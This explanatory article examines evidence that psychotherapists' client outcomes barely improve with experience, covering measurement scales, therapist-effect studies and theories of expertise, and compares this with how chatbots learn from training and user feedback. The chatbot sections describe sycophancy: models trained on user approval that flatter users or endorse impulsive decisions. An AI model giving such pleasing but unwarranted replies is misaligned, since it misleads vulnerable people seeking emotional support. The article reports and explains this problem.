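# Why counselors often fail to improve with experience, and what this means for AI that learns from users

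## How counseling is measured and how chatbots are trained

Counseling is treatment by conversation. A client who is depressed, anxious or in conflict with other people meets a counselor, often once a week, to talk through the problem and what the client might do about it. The counselor, more often called a therapist or psychotherapist in research papers, may be a psychologist, a social worker, a trainee or anyone else who treats people by talking with them. Many people now also take such problems to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that reply in ordinary language. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Use is more common among young people. In a national survey by the research organization RAND, reported in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use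 AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.8% had received counseling from a professional.

A counselor may have practised for twenty years, and a chatbot may have held millions of conversations. To learn from that experience, each needs at least a way to tell whether the people they talked to got better, and a way for that information to change their next conversation.

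### Measuring a client's change

Researchers rely mostly on what clients report about themselves, because no blood test shows whether counseling has worked. The outcome of a treatment is the change in a client's symptoms or functioning from beginning to end, and does not include how much the client liked the sessions.

Much of the research on counselors uses the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which takes five to ten minutes to fill in. The client rates 45 statements on a five-point scale from "never" to "almost always". Twenty-five of them concern symptoms ("I feel no interest in things"), eleven concern relationships ("I have frequent arguments") and nine concern work, study and other social roles. The total runs from 0 to 180, and lower is better. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) used records from a university counseling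 center where clients filled in the OQ-45 before every session. Lambert (2007), the psychologist who led the scale's development, reports in *Presidential address* that scores change over a few weeks in people who are in treatment and stay stable in people who are not, as they should if the scale measures change. Relationships improve later than symptoms do, so a short treatment may look less complete when it ends than it would a few months later.

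A shorter scale, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), covers only depression. Clients rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total of 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more is the usual threshold for a probable depressive episode. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a paper on US sleep centers, cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people that checked this threshold against diagnostic interviews. Compared with semi-structured interviews, the threshold correctly identified 88% of people who had a current episode and correctly ruled out 86% of those who did not. This is good accuracy for nine questions, but the threshold still misclassifies a fair number of people.

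A hypothetical client, Maria, scores 82 on the OQ-45 before her first session and 60 before her last. Researchers commonly describe such a change in three ways.

One measure is the effect size, *d*, which is a change divided by a standard deviation (how widely scores spread around their average) so that studies using different scales can be compared. Goldberg and colleagues subtract each client's last score from the first and divide by the pooled standard deviation of first and last scores across their whole sample. Clients' scores fell by an average of 17.17 points, a pre-post *d* of 0.94, so one standard deviation was about 18.3 points. On this scale, Maria's 22-point drop is a *d* of 22 ÷ 18.3, or 1.2.

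A pre-post *d* reflects everything that happened to the client in those weeks, including any recovery that would have come without treatment. Comparative studies therefore often use a different *d*, which is the average change in one group minus the average change in a control group, again divided by a standard deviation. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) calculates *d* this way for most of the studies it pools. These values tend to be much smaller because the control group usually improves too. A between-group *d* of 0.2 and a pre-post *d* of 0.9 should not be ranked against each other, because they measure different things.

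Another weakness of effect sizes is that they can be large when the benefit is trivial. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, gave the example of a diet. If the dieters lose two pounds on average, a control group loses nothing, and people within each group vary little, the effect size may be large. An average also hides how differently individual clients fared. Jacobson and Truax proposed judging each client separately, by whether the change is larger than measurement error and whether the client has ended up in the normal range.

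Their reliable change index deals with measurement error. A person whose condition has not altered at all will still score a little differently from one week to the next. The index is

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff, with S_diff = s√(2(1 − r))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the first and last scores, s is the standard deviation of the scale, and r is its reliability, the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people when nothing has happened in between. S_diff is the spread of differences expected from noise alone. In Jacobson and Truax's example, s is 7.5 and r is 0.80, so S_diff is 4.74. A client who goes from 32.5 to 47.5 therefore has an index of 3.16. Without real change, an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur less than one time in twenty.

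For the OQ-45, Lambert puts the threshold at 14 points, which implies an S_diff of about 7.1. Maria's 22-point improvement exceeds this threshold and gives an index of about 3.1. If she had worsened by 14 points or more, researchers would say that she had deteriorated. The index rules out noise in the questionnaire as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the counseling, a new job or the end of the exam season caused the change.

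The clinical cutoff is used to judge whether a client's final score is in the normal range. People generally expect treatment to return them to normal functioning, so Jacobson and Truax looked for a cutoff between the scores typical of people in treatment and those typical of people who are well. In the simplest case, it is halfway between the two groups' averages. On the OQ-45, the normal average is 45 and the cutoff is 63. (Lambert counts 63 itself as normal, while Goldberg and colleagues count it as clinical.) Maria's 60 is below the cutoff either way, and she has also improved reliably, so she counts as recovered.

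Such lines are not firm, because they depend on who counts as normal. For a questionnaire on marital satisfaction, Jacobson and Truax's three methods gave cutoffs of 79.4, 96.5 and 105.2. They chose the strictest because the supposedly normal sample included unhappy couples.

Three more invented clients show how far the measures can diverge:

| Client | First OQ-45 | Last OQ-45 | Pre-post *d* | Changed by 14 points or more? | Ends below the cutoff? | Result |
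|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 82 | 60 | 1.20 | Yes, better | Yes | Recovered |
| Tom | 105 | 84 | 1.15 | Yes, better | No | Improved |
| Aisha | 68 | 60 | 0.44 | No | Yes | No reliable change |
| Ben | 75 | 90 | −0.82 | Yes, worse | No | Deteriorated |

Tom's effect size is almost the same as Maria's, but he finished treatment more distressed than Maria was when she started. Aisha finished with the same score as Maria but may not have changed at all. The four clients improved by 9 points on average, a *d* of 0.49, but nobody could tell from that figure that Ben got worse.

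England's public talking-therapy service applies the same reasoning to the PHQ-9. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018) sets the clinical threshold at 10 and reliable change at 6 points, so a patient who goes from 11 to 9 has crossed the threshold without reliably improving. To count as recovered, a patient must start above the threshold on at least one of two measures, one for depression and one for anxiety, and finish below it on both. "Reliable recovery" also requires reliable improvement.

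When clients fill in questionnaires matters as much as how the scores are calculated. Most services used to try to collect questionnaires only at the beginning and end of treatment. Clients who dropped out gave no final score, and they tended to have done less well than the others, so services were likely to overestimate their results. NHS England instead has patients fill in questionnaires at every session, so there is a most recent score even for those who drop out. The service obtains outcomes for 98.5% of the patients who have a course of treatment.

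Clinicians need to read even a complete record with care. The manual describes a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who reports fewer intrusive memories. The patient may be recovering, or may have started to avoid everything that brings the memories on. If it is avoidance, the better score on those questions hides a problem that the next few sessions ought to address. The clinician has to look at the separate questions about avoidance to find out which it is.

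### The parts of a learning loop

A score alone is not enough to learn from. Suppose that in the third session Maria's counselor encourages her to call a friend she has been avoiding. This is an action. Her score before the fourth session, say 80, is a signal of the action's result, though a noisy one, because much else happened that week. The counselor can make little of the score without a standard to compare it with, such as the usual score at that point for clients who also began at 82. If Maria is behind, the counselor needs a correction, meaning some idea of what to do differently. The counselor must then make another attempt and get a new signal to find out whether the correction was a good one.

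Psychologists have described different parts of this loop. Feedback intervention theory, which de Jong and colleagues draw on, holds that people compare feedback with a goal or standard and become motivated to adapt only when they notice a gap. Goldberg and colleagues draw on research on expertise, which puts more weight on the later steps of finding specific errors, working to remove them, and repeating the attempt over a long period. The two accounts are reasonably compatible. A counselor who has weekly scores but no standard to compare them with cannot tell slow progress from ordinary progress. With a standard, the counselor can see that something is wrong but may still not know what to change.

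A counselor who sees that Maria is stuck may change course, and Maria may do better as a result. But the counselor becomes better at counseling only if some of what they learn from her also helps them with new clients. To detect this improvement, researchers need records of many clients of the same counselor over years. They can also use the same records to estimate the therapist effect, the share of the variation in outcomes that is due to which therapist a client saw.

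### How training changes a chatbot

In a chatbot, these two kinds of learning happen through separate mechanisms. The core of a chatbot is a language model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine which words are likely to come next in a text. Training means changing those numbers.

Chatbot training begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting the next fragment of a word. The resulting model can continue a text on almost any subject, including counseling, but the developer has not yet trained it to give a distressed person a reply that is useful and not just plausible.

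OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps in training the models behind ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, each response is rated, and the model's parameters are updated to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings may be based on the judgments of people or other AI models. The reward signal is the score that this process trains the model to increase.

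Developers combine several such signals. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the model behaves. For example, a user might say she has decided to stop speaking to her sister, and receive one reply that praises the decision and another that asks what happened. If the first gets the higher rating, the update makes the model more likely to give similar praise to anyone who later brings it a family quarrel.

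This procedure has all the parts of the loop. The reply is the action, the rating is the signal, the ratings of other replies are the standard, and the update is the correction. Another attempt follows at once. Human counselors don't get such regular feedback. But the loop improves whatever the rating measures, and a rating of a single reply is very different from a 22-point fall on the OQ-45 over three months.

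Ordinary use does not train a model, because its parameters normally stay fixed while people talk to it. The model learns from those conversations only if the developer collects something from them, such as ratings or transcripts, and uses it in another round of training. In roughly the first year of GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model, OpenAI released five major updates to it, each involving new training.

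Unlike training, memory changes a chatbot's replies to only one user. Many chatbots can store notes about a user, for instance that she has a sister and sleeps badly, and supply them to the model when she returns. If she deletes the notes, they no longer affect the replies. A chatbot with a good memory may thus adapt to her over many weeks, much as a counselor does, without becoming better at helping other people.

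User approval is the easiest signal for a developer to collect from conversations. It consists of immediate signs that a user liked a reply, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating or continued use. This signal is useful, and OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also like replies that flatter them. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that a model gives because it pleases the user, not because it is warranted. OpenAI's description also covers replies that feed a user's anger or encourage an impulsive act. A model should still agree when the user is right. For example, if a user has left a violent partner and asks whether that was reasonable, the model should say that it was.

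It is hard to tell from a user's rating whether advice was good or merely pleasing. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had used chatbots for mental health advice called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers cautioned that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter more than the quality of the guidance.

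## How much counselors differ and whether they improve with experience

Some counselors get better results than others. In an early and extreme case, a researcher named Ricks compared two therapists in 1974 who had treated severely troubled adolescents (retold in *A systematic review of therapist effects*, Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019). Four of the 15 adolescents who saw one therapist later developed schizophrenia, compared with 11 of the 13 who saw the other. The adolescents called the more successful therapist "supershrink". Two therapists and 28 patients are too few to show how much therapists differ in general, and chance or differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

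### The therapist effect

With such records, researchers split the variation in clients' outcomes into two parts. One is the variance between therapists, σ_t², which is how widely the therapists' average results spread around the overall average. The other is the variance among clients of the same therapist, σ_e². The therapist effect is the first part divided by the total:

therapist effect = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²)

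Even equally good therapists would have somewhat different averages, because some would happen to get clients who recover easily. Researchers therefore usually estimate the two variances with a multilevel model, a regression that groups clients by therapist and accounts for chance variation in small groups.

A therapist effect of 5% measures only how much therapists differ from one another, not how much of counseling's benefit comes from the therapist. If all the therapists in a clinic were equally good, the effect would be zero, however much their clients improved.

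The figure also makes the differences between therapists look smaller than they are, because variances are squares. In the university clinic that Goldberg and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of clients' improvement on the OQ-45 was about 20 points. If therapists accounted for 5% of the variance, the standard deviation of their true averages would be √0.05 × 20, or about 4.5 points. Clients of a therapist who is better than five out of six colleagues would improve by about 4.5 points more than the average therapist's clients, and by about 9 points more than clients of a therapist who is worse than five out of six. If Maria, who went from 82 to 60, had improved by 9 points less, she would have finished at 69, above the cutoff of 63. Still, 95% of the variance would lie among clients of the same therapist, including differences in how ill they were, what else happened in their lives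 and error in the questionnaire.

Baldwin and Imel also found an average of about 5% in a 2013 review of 46 studies, whose estimates ranged from 0% to 55%. Johns and colleagues set out to update that review and found 20 further studies from 2012 to 2016. The weighted average was again 5%, with estimates from 0.2% to 29%. In several of these studies, the most effective therapists had about twice the recovery rate of the least effective.

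### Why the estimates vary

Part of the range is probably noise. Half the studies in Baldwin and Imel's review had nine therapists or fewer, and one unusual therapist can strongly affect the result in such a small group. The estimate of 29% came from a trial with ten therapists who treated pregnant women with substance use problems, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out one therapist. Johns and colleagues also found that studies with more therapists tended to report smaller effects (a correlation of −0.67), and they suspected that small studies with large effects were overrepresented in the literature.

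Estimates of the therapist effect also depend on statistical choices. Two research teams studied brief, low-intensity treatment in similar English services, using the same questionnaires. One estimated the effect at about 1% and the other at 6 to 7%. The team with the lower estimate had analyzed each session's score separately and had not adjusted for how severe clients' symptoms were at the start.

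But some of the variation seems to be real. Therapists appear to differ more when their clients are more severely ill. The average effect was 2.4% in university counseling centers, where most clients are students with milder problems, while two studies in specialist services reported 12% and 21%. In one British primary care study, the effect ranged from 1% to 10% depending on severity. The number of sessions seems to matter even more. In a 2017 study also included in the review, Saxon and colleagues estimated an effect of 2% for clients who had two sessions and 40% for those who had 20 or more. A therapist has little time to affect a client in two sessions. The 40% figure should be treated with some caution, though, because therapists also influence which clients stay that long.

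If length and freedom of contact increase the differences between counselors, a highly standardized treatment should reduce them. Feliciano, Staples and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression*, using records of 8,145 clients and 44 therapists at an Australian online clinic. Clients worked through five lessons over eight weeks, and a therapist offered to contact them weekly by telephone or message. Earlier research at the clinic found that therapists averaged 111 minutes per client in total. Differences between therapists accounted for 1.5% of the variance in clients' anxiety and 1.4% of the variance in their depression.

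Even such small percentages can matter in a large service. Feliciano and colleagues estimated that 51.9% of clients at least halved their depression score with the most successful therapist, against 40.2% with the least successful. The gap is about 12 clients in every hundred, but these are the two extremes among 44 therapists, and each estimate could be off by five to seven points. The result is also less certain because many clients skipped some of the weekly questionnaires, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. When they repeated the analysis without those estimates, they no longer found reliable differences between therapists in how much symptoms fell over time. Therapists differed more clearly in the share of their clients who finished the course, which ranged from 47% to 71%.

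A therapist may also be better at one type of therapy than another, which a single average would hide. In *Are some therapists more effective when they deliver one type of therapy* (2026), Coyne, Constantino, Gaines and co-workers combined trials in which the same 30 therapists had given both cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on current thoughts and habits, and psychodynamic therapy, which explores underlying conflicts and relationships. Of these therapists, 53% did similarly well with both, while 47% did better with one, by a *d* of 0.21 to 0.65. The trials had only 492 patients in all, so the result for any particular therapist is uncertain, but the variation across the group was larger than chance would produce.

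### Comparing novices with veterans

Therapists who differ this much have room to improve, and experience is an obvious possible reason some are better than others. The simplest test is to compare experienced therapists with beginners at one point in time.

The best-known evidence that experience helps comes from a 1995 meta-analysis by Stein and Lambert, which pooled studies comparing more and less experienced therapists, including some that compared trainees with professional staff. According to Goldberg and colleagues, it concluded that more experienced therapists had modestly better outcomes and fewer clients who dropped out. Later comparisons have mostly not found the advantage in outcomes. In 2006, for example, Okiishi and colleagues looked at 71 therapists and 6,499 clients and found that neither experience nor type of training explained differences in results. *Differences among trainees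 in client outcomes associated with the phase model* (Budge, Owen and colleagues, 2013) tested the role of training level in a large sample and also found no advantage for more experienced clinicians.

The randomized trial *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* also supports this. Researchers chose 23 therapists by their level of training and their interpersonal skills, and each therapist saw two clients for seven sessions. Training made a negligible difference to outcomes, but clients of therapists with better interpersonal skills improved more. Because each therapist saw only two clients, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit of training.

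None of these comparisons can show whether a given therapist improves. Experienced therapists differ from beginners in age, training and the jobs they hold, and the least successful beginners may have left the profession. Years since the degree is also a crude measure of experience, because it leaves out everything a therapist did as a student and treats someone who saw five clients a year the same as someone who saw a hundred. Records of the same therapists over time avoid most of these problems.

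In 2005, Leon and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether therapists improve with experience. They compared 83 pairs of similar patients, each pair treated by the same therapist at different times. Overall, the later patient did not improve faster than the earlier one. The later patient improved faster only when the interval between the two was short, from 15 to 75 days, which is odd if experience builds up gradually.

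### Following 170 therapists over time

Goldberg and colleagues did the first large study of this kind, using over 18 years of records on 170 therapists and 6,591 patients from the counseling center of a large US university. The center did not limit how many therapy sessions students could have. Staff assigned patients mainly by which therapist had an opening, without regard to how ill the patient was. This makes it less likely that senior therapists systematically received the hardest cases, although the assignment was not truly random.

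The researchers kept only patients who began in the clinical range, with an OQ-45 score of at least 63, and who attended at least three individual sessions. They included only therapists with at least ten such patients. The therapists had 4.73 years of data on average, though half had 2.56 years or less. Some were trainees, some were licensed professionals, and 36 began as trainees and became licensed during the study.

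They then modeled each patient's pre-post *d* as follows:

Y_ij = γ₀₀ + γ₁₀ × Time + [U₀j + U₁j × Time + e_ij]

Y_ij is the *d* of patient *i*, whom therapist *j* treated. Time is the number of years between the therapist's first patient in the records and the start of this patient's treatment. γ₀₀ is the average result with first patients, and γ₁₀ is the average change in results with each further year. U₀j is how much better or worse than average therapist *j*'s results were at the start, and U₁j is how much faster or slower than average they changed. e_ij is the part of the patient's result that the other terms don't account for.

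For instance, suppose γ₀₀ is 0.95 and γ₁₀ is −0.012. A therapist whose U₀j is 0.10 and whose U₁j is 0.02 would start with an average *d* of 1.05. This would rise by 0.02 − 0.012, or 0.008, a year and reach 1.09 after five years. Over the same period, the average therapist's *d* would fall from 0.95 to 0.89. If therapists generally learned from experience, γ₁₀ would be positive.

The average *d* fell slightly with experience, by 0.012 a year, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.021 to −0.004. When the researchers measured experience in patients instead of years, *d* fell by 0.002 with each additional patient. Other measures of success, such as whether patients improved reliably and whether they finished below the clinical cutoff, also showed small declines.

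A yearly drop of 0.012 is about a fifth of a point on the OQ-45. Over 4.73 years it adds up to roughly one point, while the average patient improved by 17 points. Goldberg and colleagues equate the yearly decline to one fewer successful outcome for every 148 patients. No therapist could notice a change this small, and the study detected it only because it had thousands of patients.

The trends also varied between therapists. When the researchers fitted a separate line to each therapist's results, 67 of the 170 lines (39%) sloped upward. These slopes are weak evidence of learning, because half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and a line through so few scattered points can slope steeply by chance. Some lines implied impossibly large gains or losses of more than four standard deviations a year. About half of the lines would have sloped upward even if no therapist had changed.

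The multilevel model gives more cautious estimates because it gives less weight to therapists with few patients. The estimated variance of the therapists' slopes is 0.00028, or a standard deviation of about 0.017 a year. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, as such models assume, only about a quarter of therapists were truly improving. Even a therapist two standard deviations above the average would have gained only about 0.02 a year, or less than half a point on the OQ-45. So therapists differed in how their results changed, but hardly any can have changed much.

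These therapists could see their patients' OQ-45 scores throughout, which many counselors cannot, so a lack of outcome data cannot by itself explain why their results failed to improve. Trainees also had one to three hours of supervision a week, with supervisors who watched recordings of some sessions. But therapists were free to use the scores as they saw fit, and some may have paid little attention to them. In a later summary, Goldberg and colleagues contrast this center with an agency that worked scores into supervision and skills practice, where results improved slightly.

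Early termination, which the researchers defined as leaving after one or two sessions, did seem to become less common at the university center as therapists gained experience. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of a therapist's experience, and would be about 17% lower after ten years if the trend continued. The evidence is weaker than for the decline in outcomes, because the trend was not statistically significant when the researchers measured experience by the number of patients a therapist had seen. The paper also describes coding patients who left early as 0 and those who stayed as 1, and with that coding the negative coefficient would mean that more patients left early. Its text consistently reports a fall, however, so the description of the coding may be reversed. A fall would agree with Stein and Lambert's finding that experienced therapists lose fewer clients.

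### Other explanations for the decline

A fall in measured outcomes need not mean that therapists became less skilled. Experienced therapists might see more distressed patients, for example, or have less time for each. They might also be better at keeping doubtful patients past the second session. Those patients would then enter the analysis and pull down the average, while a beginner's doubtful patients would leave too early to count. Goldberg and colleagues reran their model to test these and several other possibilities:

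| Possible explanation | Test | Change in *d* per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (main result) | None | −0.012 |
| Experienced therapists see more distressed patients, or treat them for longer | Adjust for first OQ-45 score and number of sessions | −0.013 |
| Short-term trainees distort the trend | Leave out therapists with less than a year of data | −0.012 |
| Therapists had already reached their peak | Adjust for years since starting graduate school | −0.015 |
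| Older therapists differ from younger ones | Adjust for age at first patient | −0.015 |
| Caseloads grow with experience | Adjust for new patients in each three-month period | about −0.014 |
| Experienced therapists keep more doubtful patients | Adjust for the share of patients leaving early in each period | about −0.015 |
| A few patients had extreme results | Leave them out | −0.013 |
| A few therapists changed very sharply | Leave them out | −0.012 |
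| A few therapists had very many patients | Leave them out | −0.015 |

(The figures for caseload and early termination are the three-month changes multiplied by four.)

The decline barely changed. To check further whether therapists had already peaked, the researchers tested whether those who arrived with less experience changed differently over time, and found no sign that they did. This counts against the idea that beginners were improving while veterans lowered the average, though a modest difference might have been missed because so many of the records were short.

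These tests don't rule out other explanations. As trainees become staff, they lose supervision and may take on harder cases. Adjusting for the first OQ-45 score only partly accounts for the difference in cases, because two patients who both score 85 may differ greatly in how long they have been ill or how much support they have at home. Other things at the center also change as therapists gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues mention that considerable distress has become more common among students who seek counseling. If students' problems became harder to treat over those 18 years, therapists' results could fall even while their skills improved, and the model has no separate term for the calendar year. Burnout, which the researchers suggest studying, would be a real decline in therapists' work but would not show that they had failed to learn.

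The setting also limits the findings. The patients were 22.6 years old on average, few had severe mental illness, and half had six sessions or fewer. Therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variance in outcomes at this center, which leaves little room for experience to matter. Patients with more severe problems, whose outcomes seem to depend more on which therapist they see, might also benefit more from an experienced one.

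### The German replication

*Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis in a different health system, using routine records from 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a large university outpatient clinic in Germany. It measured therapists' experience by the days since their first patient and by the number of patients they had already treated. The outcomes were change in general symptoms, response to treatment, remission (being largely free of symptoms at the end) and early termination.

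Experience was largely unrelated to these outcomes. On average, the German therapists neither improved nor got worse, and their rates of early termination did not fall. The study therefore supports the US finding that therapists did not improve, but it casts doubt on both small trends.

The one hint of progress was that the German therapists seemed to need fewer sessions to reach the same results as they gained experience. Germer and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but if it is correct, it would matter to clients and to clinics with waiting lists. Comparing first and last scores cannot detect this kind of learning, because a therapist who brings clients from 82 to 60 in 15 sessions and later does it in 12 has the same pre-post *d* both times.

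### Studies of trainees

Counselors should be most likely to improve during training, when they have the least skill and receive the most supervision. Hill and colleagues followed 23 doctoral trainees in a 2015 study that Goldberg and colleagues describe. The trainees became better at using helping skills, and both they and their clients reported a stronger working alliance, which means agreement on goals and tasks and a good bond. But their clients' symptoms did not improve more than before, although a study of 23 trainees could detect only a fairly large effect.

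Zumbul and Kivlighan reported a more favorable result in a 2026 study, which the psychologist Daryl Chow describes in detail. They had 16 years of data on 45 doctoral trainees and 192 clients at a US university service. The trainees practiced psychodynamic therapy, and treatments were long, averaging about 60 sessions. Every trainee had an hour of individual supervision a week and two hours of group supervision every other week, and supervisors reviewed recordings of the sessions. Zumbul and Kivlighan measured experience in hours of supervised client contact and looked at OQ-45 scores from every eighth session.

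More hours of experience were associated with lower client distress (*d* = 0.31), especially among clients who were more distressed at the start. This effect is much larger than any in the studies by Goldberg and colleagues or Germer and colleagues, which suggests that close supervision may make experience more useful.

It is not clear, however, that the trainees became better therapists in general. Trainees gain hours while their clients spend more time in therapy, and clients tend to improve over 60 sessions anyway, so researchers have to separate the two effects before crediting the trainee's experience. The order in which a trainee saw clients gives a more direct test. If trainees carried what they learned from one client over to the next, experience should have helped later clients more. Zumbul and Kivlighan expected this and did not find it. Chow concludes that the trainees learned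 how to help the particular clients they were discussing with their supervisors, and that this did not transfer to new ones. The study had just over four clients per trainee, which limited its chance of detecting such a transfer, so the question remains open.

Researchers have also begun to track measures other than symptom change. In *Do therapists become more culturally humble with experience?*, Coneys, Toomey and colleagues (2025) studied cultural humility, which means openness and respect toward a client's cultural background. The change in cultural humility from the start to the end of a client's treatment did not grow significantly as therapists gained experience.

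### Whether counselors stagnate or decline

"Stagnate" fairly describes average outcomes in the two large studies that followed therapists over time. In the US study, even the most favorable end of the confidence interval was slightly below zero, so an average improvement at that center is unlikely. The German study reached the same conclusion about improvement in a different health system.

It is less clear that therapists stagnate over their whole careers. Half of the US therapists had under three years of data, and many had started seeing clients before the records began. They may have learned a good deal in their first months of practice, which could also help explain the modest advantage that Stein and Lambert found for experienced therapists. Even if symptom outcomes stagnate, therapists may get better at keeping clients and at the skills that trainees learn, and may need less time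 for a treatment, although the evidence for each of these is thin.

The claim that therapists generally get worse with experience is much harder to defend. It rests mainly on one US university center, where the yearly change was tiny and could partly reflect changes in the students who came for help. The German researchers did not find a decline. Even if the US estimate is exactly right, the decline is small compared with the differences between therapists. Therapists at that center differed unusually little, yet one who was a standard deviation above average still had an advantage of about 0.11 in *d*. At 0.012 a year, the average decline would take about nine years to cancel that advantage. A student choosing between two therapists there would have learned more from their past results than from their years of practice.

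## Why seeing more clients teaches counselors so little

Experience makes people better at many jobs. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, and experienced fire commanders notice signs that a house is about to collapse. In other occupations, long experience makes people more confident but does little to improve their skill. Kahneman and Klein set out to explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. Klein had spent much of his career studying fire commanders and other skilled professionals. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate well enough to predict how they would do, and he felt just as sure after results from the training school showed that his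 forecasts were almost worthless.

### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as a form of recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of earlier cases, and memory supplies the answer. This works only under two conditions. The situation must provide valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

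The cues can be imperfect. Good poker players lose many hands, but good bets still pay off more often than bad ones, and they soon find out how each hand ended. Picking individual stocks fails the first condition, because a share's price already reflects whatever public information could predict.

Counseling seems to meet the first condition at least in part, since clients' early questionnaire scores predict fairly well who will get worse. The second condition is the problem. Kahneman thought that psychotherapists may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A counselor sees within seconds whether a remark has upset a client, and within a week whether the client has come back, but it is much harder to find out whether the client is well a year later. A counselor could therefore become very good at running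 a session without getting any better at helping clients recover, much like the trainees whose helping skills improved while their clients' results did not. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions.

The charge that psychotherapists lack expertise goes back at least to 1992, when the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether their experienced members performed well. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants did, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists did not. He attributed good performance partly to predictable outcomes and good feedback, the factors that Kahneman and Klein later chose. In *Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2014), Tracey, Wampold and colleagues reviewed research on clinical judgment and treatment outcomes and found Shanteau's verdict on psychotherapy reasonable. They argued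 that an important reason for the lack of expertise was that therapists neither seek nor receive adequate information about how their clients do. Their claim was about the profession as a whole, and they accepted that some therapists may be experts.

Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He made the diagnosis by feeling patients' tongues, and each new patient seemed to confirm his method, but he was always right because his hands were spreading the disease.

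Hogarth and colleagues call an environment "kind" if feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the action that produced it, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. They classify an environment by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases where the person will apply the lesson. The environment is kind, though possibly noisy, if these differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have performed.

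### Clients who leave without saying why

Counselors have a similar gap in their experience, because many clients stop coming. *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited* (Hill, Spiegel and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Swift and Greenberg in which 17% of experienced therapists' clients and 27% of trainees' clients ended treatment prematurely. Losses at the beginning can be much larger. In one review, the share of clients who came back for at least one session after the intake interview ranged from 20% to 70% among doctoral trainees.

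It is hard for a counselor to know why a client has stopped coming. Some clients stop because they already have what they came for, though Hill and colleagues think that a failure to form a working alliance is the more common reason. A counselor who never hears the reason can assume that the client got what they needed.

Questionnaires do not fully solve this. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) used records from a university center that gave clients the OQ-45 questionnaire before every session. Of the more than 7,000 clients who came over five years, only 4,253, about six in ten, had the two scores needed to calculate any change.

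Counselors can draw the wrong lesson when they don't see how clients who leave early fare. Suppose a counselor sees 20 clients in a year. Six leave early, two of whom have improved, and ten of the 14 who stay improve. The true success rate is 12 in 20, or 60%, but the rate the counselor sees, among clients who stay, is 71%. The next year the counselor adopts a blunter style. Ten of 20 clients leave early, two of whom have improved, and eight of the ten who stay improve. The true rate has fallen to 50%, but the visible rate has risen to 80%, so the counselor has good reason to think the new style works.

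Even when treatment ends as planned, some clients later relapse and others continue to improve. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2015) observe in *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* that assessments six months to a year after treatment are rare, so therapists usually learn how a client's life went only if the client returns. This picture is also biased, because people who stay well have little reason to come back.

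### What clients keep to themselves

Clients who stay may still hide that treatment is going badly. Hatfield and colleagues asked practicing US psychologists in an open question how they know that a client has become worse. The most common answer, from 17 of 36 respondents, was that the client tells them. Only four mentioned a rating scale. The survey was mailed to 300 psychologists, so the 36 may not be typical. If counselors rely on clients to report bad news, they will miss whatever clients find awkward to say.

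Some of the feedback that clients find awkward to give is about the counselor. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes a second questionnaire for clients who are doing worse than expected. About a third of these clients have problems within the therapy, either with the working alliance or with their own motivation. Another third have problems outside it, such as too little support or a stressful event, and the remaining third have both. In one item, clients rate the statement "My therapist seems glad to see me", a subject few people would raise with their therapist face to face.

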